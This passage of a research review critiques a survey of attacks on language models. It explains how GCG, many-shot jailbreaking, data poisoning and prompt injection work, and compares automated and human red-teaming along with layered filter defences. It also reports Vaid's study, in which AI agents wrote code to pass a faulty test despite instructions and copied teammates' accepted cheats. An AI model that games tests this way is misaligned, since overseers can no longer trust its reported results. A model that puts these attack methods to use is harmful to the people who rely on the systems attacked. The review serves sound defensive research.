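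A record of real incidents would do most to settle the matter, if it included who each attacker was and what access they had at the start. ATLAS's case studies could supply part of it. ATLAS also now grades each technique by the evidence for its use, with "feasible" for those shown to work in research, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The record would be biased, since a state that planted a good backdoor might never appear in it. Researchers could test web poisoning more directly by publishing harmless, distinctive documents on ordinary websites and checking whether later models had learned from them. If a few hundred such documents regularly reached the training data, it would be hard to keep treating data poisoning as an insider attack.

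### Does each attack have one place?

The highest-access rule should give every attack a single class, but Verma and colleagues put several attacks in two. They list Wikipedia poisoning under infusion attacks, which work through material the model reads while answering, and again under training attacks. By their own rule it belongs only under training attacks, because Carlini's team targeted the snapshots that developers train on. Editing a page in the hope that a chatbot will retrieve it the same afternoon is a different attack, and it needs a different remedy because checking the training data would not stop it.

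Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a prompt-search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, can fall into different classes depending on which model the attacker runs it on. GCG adds filler to the end of a forbidden request and replaces it piece by piece with text that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. The attacker has to run backward passes through a model to choose the replacements. Zou and colleagues did this on open proxy models and reported that the resulting prompts also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT and Claude. Verma and colleagues therefore class GCG as a direct attack, but they note that it could count as a training attack if somebody ran it on the target model.

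The distinction between direct attacks and training attacks is sensible, but it is hard to apply to methods that could work either way. Verma and colleagues count a method as transferable only if its inventors have shown in thorough experiments that its prompts carry over to other models. They defend this as a cautious policy that relies on evidence, not on theoretical potential. But a method can then count as a training attack until somebody publishes a transfer experiment, and as a direct attack afterward, even though closed models were just as exposed to it before.

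Attacks don't transfer reliably between models. Verma and colleagues cite later experiments in which prompts optimised on one open model often failed on others, especially on models trained to match people's preferences between answers. A defender would need to know whether a method transfers to their own model, which the method's single place in a taxonomy can't show.

Verma and colleagues classify compromised tools inconsistently. In a passage on assistants that call outside functions, they write that an attack through a compromised function would be a direct attack. Their table of attacker capabilities lists compromised tools under infusion attacks, which fits their definitions much better. In the same passage, they also promise to discuss direct attacks "in the next section", although the passage is already in the section on direct attacks. The passage looks like a leftover from the preprint,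 where jailbreaks and direct attacks were separate classes.

Verma and colleagues' classification of many-shot jailbreaking is harder to explain as a slip. In this technique, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and the model tends to follow the pattern. They list it as an infusion attack because it works through examples in the model's context. But a user can type or paste those examples into the text box, so it should be a direct attack if attacks are sorted by access. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it as "data poisoning", even though it involves no training data.

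In their defence, Verma and colleagues say they group the lower levels of the taxonomy "more loosely". Their example is attacks that extract training data, which have their own subgroup although other attacks can leak training data too. This is a fair answer to overlaps within a class, but it doesn't cover Wikipedia poisoning, GCG, compromised tools or many-shot jailbreaking, which cross the boundaries between the main classes, where the access rule is supposed to determine an attack's class.

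Researchers have not agreed on entry points or any other basis for sorting attacks, and others have published little that uses or criticises this scheme. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, mention it in one neutral sentence and then sort attacks differently. Their class of "infrastructure attacks" includes the poisoning of both knowledge bases and training sets, so Wikipedia poisoning falls into a single class, but the class merges two problems that need different defences. *Red teaming large language models*, a review from November 2025, uses five groups, some defined by method, such as prompt-based attacks, and others by result, such as model degradation.

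Some taxonomies avoid the problem by not assigning each attack to a single category. Vassilev and colleagues give each type of attack an identification number and list it under every objective it can serve, so direct prompt injection appears under all four. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang record each attack's stage, objective, mechanism and required capability separately, and deliberately don't treat attack names as exclusive categories. These taxonomies are more accurate, but a single ordered list is better at helping a small team decide where to start.

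An experiment could show how much the double entries matter. Several security engineers would each sort the same hundred published attacks, using only the access rule, and then compare their answers. If they agreed on nearly all of them, the double entries would be editing mistakes that Verma et al. could easily correct. If they repeatedly disagreed about attacks that pass through public data or proxy models, the classes would need redrawing, most likely by separating people who can influence training data from people who control the training.

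## What the survey advises red teams to do, and the evidence for it

Verma and colleagues end the journal version with nine recommendations for red teams:

1. Adapt a published list of risks to the field where the system will work.
2. Look beyond prompts to side channels, fine-tuning, the supply chain and the rest of the system.
3. Combine manual and automated attacks.
4. Choose testers and annotators whose backgrounds suit the harms under study, and have a procedure for settling their disagreements.
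5. Record the harmless requests that a system refuses, as well as the attacks that succeed.
6. Keep records of attacks, their variants and the fixes, including whether each attack transfers to other models.
7. Check the integrity of data, weights and outside tools, and isolate tools while they run.
8. Protect compound systems in several layers, and test how the parts interact.
9. Test long conversations, and requests whose harm depends on context.

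The advice on record-keeping and supply chains applies ordinary security practice to language models and is hard to object to. Other recommendations are more debatable, either because experienced testers disagree or because newer experiments have superseded the evidence.

### Where to start testing

Verma and colleagues think red teams focus too much on prompts. They argue that red teams should look for weaknesses across a model's whole life cycle, just as security engineers protect every layer of a network.

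In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team instead recommends starting from the damage a failure could do and working back to the ways an attacker might cause it. A model that summarises patient records needs more attention than the same model in a creative-writing tool. The model's abilities also matter, since testing a small model for attacks hidden in a certain text encoding wastes time if the model cannot read that encoding.

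The team also found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One vision model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. The team cites an earlier analysis of 100 web pages that had evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

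This is a good reason to try simple attacks first, but a weaker one for ignoring the model's internals and training, because testers who mostly work on finished products will mostly find weaknesses that show up there. They would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which would also be absent from any collection of noticed attacks.

Despite their different starting points, both sides want red teams to attack the complete application, and Verma and colleagues add that its filters should be switched on. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions, planted instructions in material the application would read, and eventually extracted private user data. They wrote every prompt by hand, but the attack required them to understand the whole system.

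The disagreement is mostly about order and budget. A law firm that rents a model cannot inspect the model's training data, and if the firm started by thinking about consequences, it would quickly come to its own document collection. It could then use the survey's entry points to check for anything it missed. The model's developer has less choice about testing the training process, because hardly anyone else can.

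### Do people still find more than machines?

Verma and colleagues recommend including people on red teams, partly because people's attacks are more varied than machine-written ones. They cite research in which machine-written attacks clustered around a few themes, but also mention a 2024 method whose attacks were about as diverse as human testers' attacks.

The survey's main evidence on long conversations is an experiment in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced testers tried to draw out 240 harmful behaviours from a small open model, Llama 3 8B, under each of four defences. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

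On three of the defences, people beat the combined score of six automated attacks by about 20 to 65 percentage points. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, they succeeded 70.4% of the time. Cygnet's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues did not run those attacks themselves and warn against comparing the two figures directly.

Verma and colleagues cite this as evidence that human attackers do better over many turns than in single-turn tests, and better than automated attacks. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, because the people could use many turns and the automated attacks used only one. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. Li and colleagues did not test people limited to one message or automated attacks that used several turns.

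In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only about 5% of users automated anything, and they may have solved more because they were more skilled.

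Users who combined manual and automated attacks, as Verma and colleagues recommend, solved 63.1% of challenges, while users who relied only on automation solved 76.9%. This gap doesn't necessarily count against the recommendation, since people may have switched methods because a challenge was hard. Manual attackers were also faster on some challenges that called for creative reasoning.

Public competitions have since made larger comparisons possible. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies, in which participants attacked 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later contest on indirect prompt injection. In that contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648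 of them, about 3%, succeeded.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used scenarios from that contest to test GPT-Red, a model they had trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their own tasks, so both sides kept improving. For the test, the researchers replaced the human-written attacks with machine-written ones and aimed them at GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average, even with no chance to try out its attacks first.

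The size of that gap should be interpreted cautiously. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that each attempt takes far less effort for a machine than for a person. GPT-Red could also practise on its target with a tool that showed the target's full reasoning and token probabilities, which an ordinary user would not see. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack.

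Still, on present evidence, people no longer outperform automated attackers at prompt injection with a fixed goal. It is less certain whether they still lead at long conversational jailbreaks, where Li's testers did so well. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, and its published comparison with people does not cover them. It would be surprising if people still led by 65 points, but a fair test would give both sides the same number of turns and the same feedback.

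Automated attackers may also be catching up with humans in the variety of their attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against a single model, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many models with different weaknesses made it adapt its attacks to each one.

People still have to decide what an automated attacker is allowed to do and what counts as success. Otherwise, it can succeed by editing things that no real attacker could reach. GPT-Red could change only a limited part of what its target read, such as one search result, and it received no reward for attacks that broke the rules. These limits, built into its training, are a threat model in the survey's sense.

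Judging the results can also require specialists. Microsoft's team found that models could recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough but were less reliable at judging content about medicine and cybersecurity. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because red-teamers have no standard measure of success.

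### What general-purpose filters missed in finance

Three of the survey's co-authors later worked on a study that tests the survey's advice to adapt lists of risks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew up a list for finance that includes market abuse, leaks of confidential information and improper investment advice. They then collected 10,400 inputs from four red-teaming events on financial question-answering systems. Trained annotators, usually at least three per input, labelled 5,898 of the inputs unsafe.

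The researchers ran the inputs through four openly available safety filters, which are themselves language models trained to spot harmful text. With their standard instructions, the filters caught very little:

| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught | Caught with finance risks added | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
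| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% → 32.8% |

The false alarms come from a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should have blocked. Given descriptions of the financial risks, ShieldGemma became much better at catching requests for investment advice, but it also flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions. All the filters missed a question about how to keep evidence of non-compliance out of a quarterly disclosure.

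The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the filters' developers had trained them on other categories. Also, 1,687 of the unsafe inputs were prompt injections or jailbreaks, for which the makers of Llama Guard offer a separate tool that the researchers did not test. But even on subjects the filters were supposed to cover, such as violence and weapons, they did worse than their developers had reported. The results support the advice to test a filter in the field where it will be used, but they do not show how well a filter trained on financial examples would do.

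They also show why Verma and colleagues want red teams to record needless refusals. A team that counted only the unsafe inputs would have picked the adapted ShieldGemma as the best of the four. Gehrmann and colleagues give an example in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The filter would block about 100 harmless queries for every malicious one, even if it never missed an attack.

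Whether a refusal is needless also depends on the field. A tool that researches companies may have to answer questions about child labour, which a general-purpose filter could easily block. Verma and colleagues warn that users look for workarounds when controls are too strict, which can make a system less safe.

### How much does a second layer of defence add?

Verma and colleagues divide defences into three classes. One class, extrinsic defences, leaves the model unchanged and acts on its inputs and outputs. These defences include content filters, added safety reminders, and perplexity filters, which block text so unnatural that an automated search probably produced it. They generally require only black-box access, so a company that rents a model can use them.

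Intrinsic defences change the model itself, for example through safety training or adversarial training, which prepares a model to withstand attacks. They require transparent access, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model. Holistic defences combine several safeguards or change the system's design, and the access they need depends on the safeguards or changes involved. A law firm could put two filters around a rented model, but only the provider could remove an API setting that leaks information. The boundaries between these categories are a little loose. Verma and colleagues discuss pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, alongside the extrinsic defences, but their table does not classify it as extrinsic.

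Verma et al. expect layered safeguards to work well because the safeguards' mistakes are "likely to be uncorrelated", but they cite no measurements for this. The benefit of adding a layer depends on how correlated the mistakes are. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% (0.1 × 0.1) get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when the filters miss exactly the same attacks.

Most real pairs probably fall in between. If each filter misses a share *p* of attacks and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 3.7%.

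The finance study gives some reason to expect filters to make correlated mistakes. The version of AEGIS that Gehrmann and colleagues tested is built on Llama Guard, and all four filters have categories meant for a general audience. Some inputs got past every filter under both sets of instructions. The overlap was only partial, since both versions of Llama Guard missed a question about buying a gun for self-defence that the other two filters caught.

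Gehrmann and colleagues do not report how often the filters failed together, but each filter's score limits what the combined miss rate could be. With the standard instructions, the four filters combined would have missed about 54% of the unsafe inputs if their errors were independent. Stacking these weak filters would therefore have left a weak defence even if Verma and colleagues were right about independence. The true figure must be roughly between 44%, if no two filters caught the same input, and 78%, if the best filter caught everything the others did.

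Layered defences are weaker against an attacker who can keep changing an attack until it passes every layer. Recent work such as *The Attacker Moves Second* has found that defences often fail once testers adapt their attacks to them. Repeated attempts also help attackers. On Crucible, fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved about 49% of the challenges they took on. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of stronger prompt injections still succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give an attacker a 98% chance of at least one success.

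For this reason, a layer that detects repeated attempts could be more useful than another filter. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that a blocked request could trigger a manual review or suspend the user's access. This would work best against an attacker who enters prompts directly, since someone who plants instructions on a web page has no account to suspend.

### Failures that spread between agents

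Verma and colleagues warn that compound systems can fail in ways that tests of the separate parts would miss. In their examples, an attacker causes the failure, for instance with a prompt that gets a model to copy it into its output and so spreads to other systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a failure that did not require an attacker.

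Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. A red team that tested one agent at a time would have badly underestimated the problem.

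Vaid added an AI reviewer, but that did not solve the problem either. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The failure came from leaving rejected work where other agents could read it. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them. One warning cut the number to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

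Although Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, this was not an attack. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be very different in other work. The rates also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work. Red teams could do the same and also check what happens to work that a reviewer has rejected.
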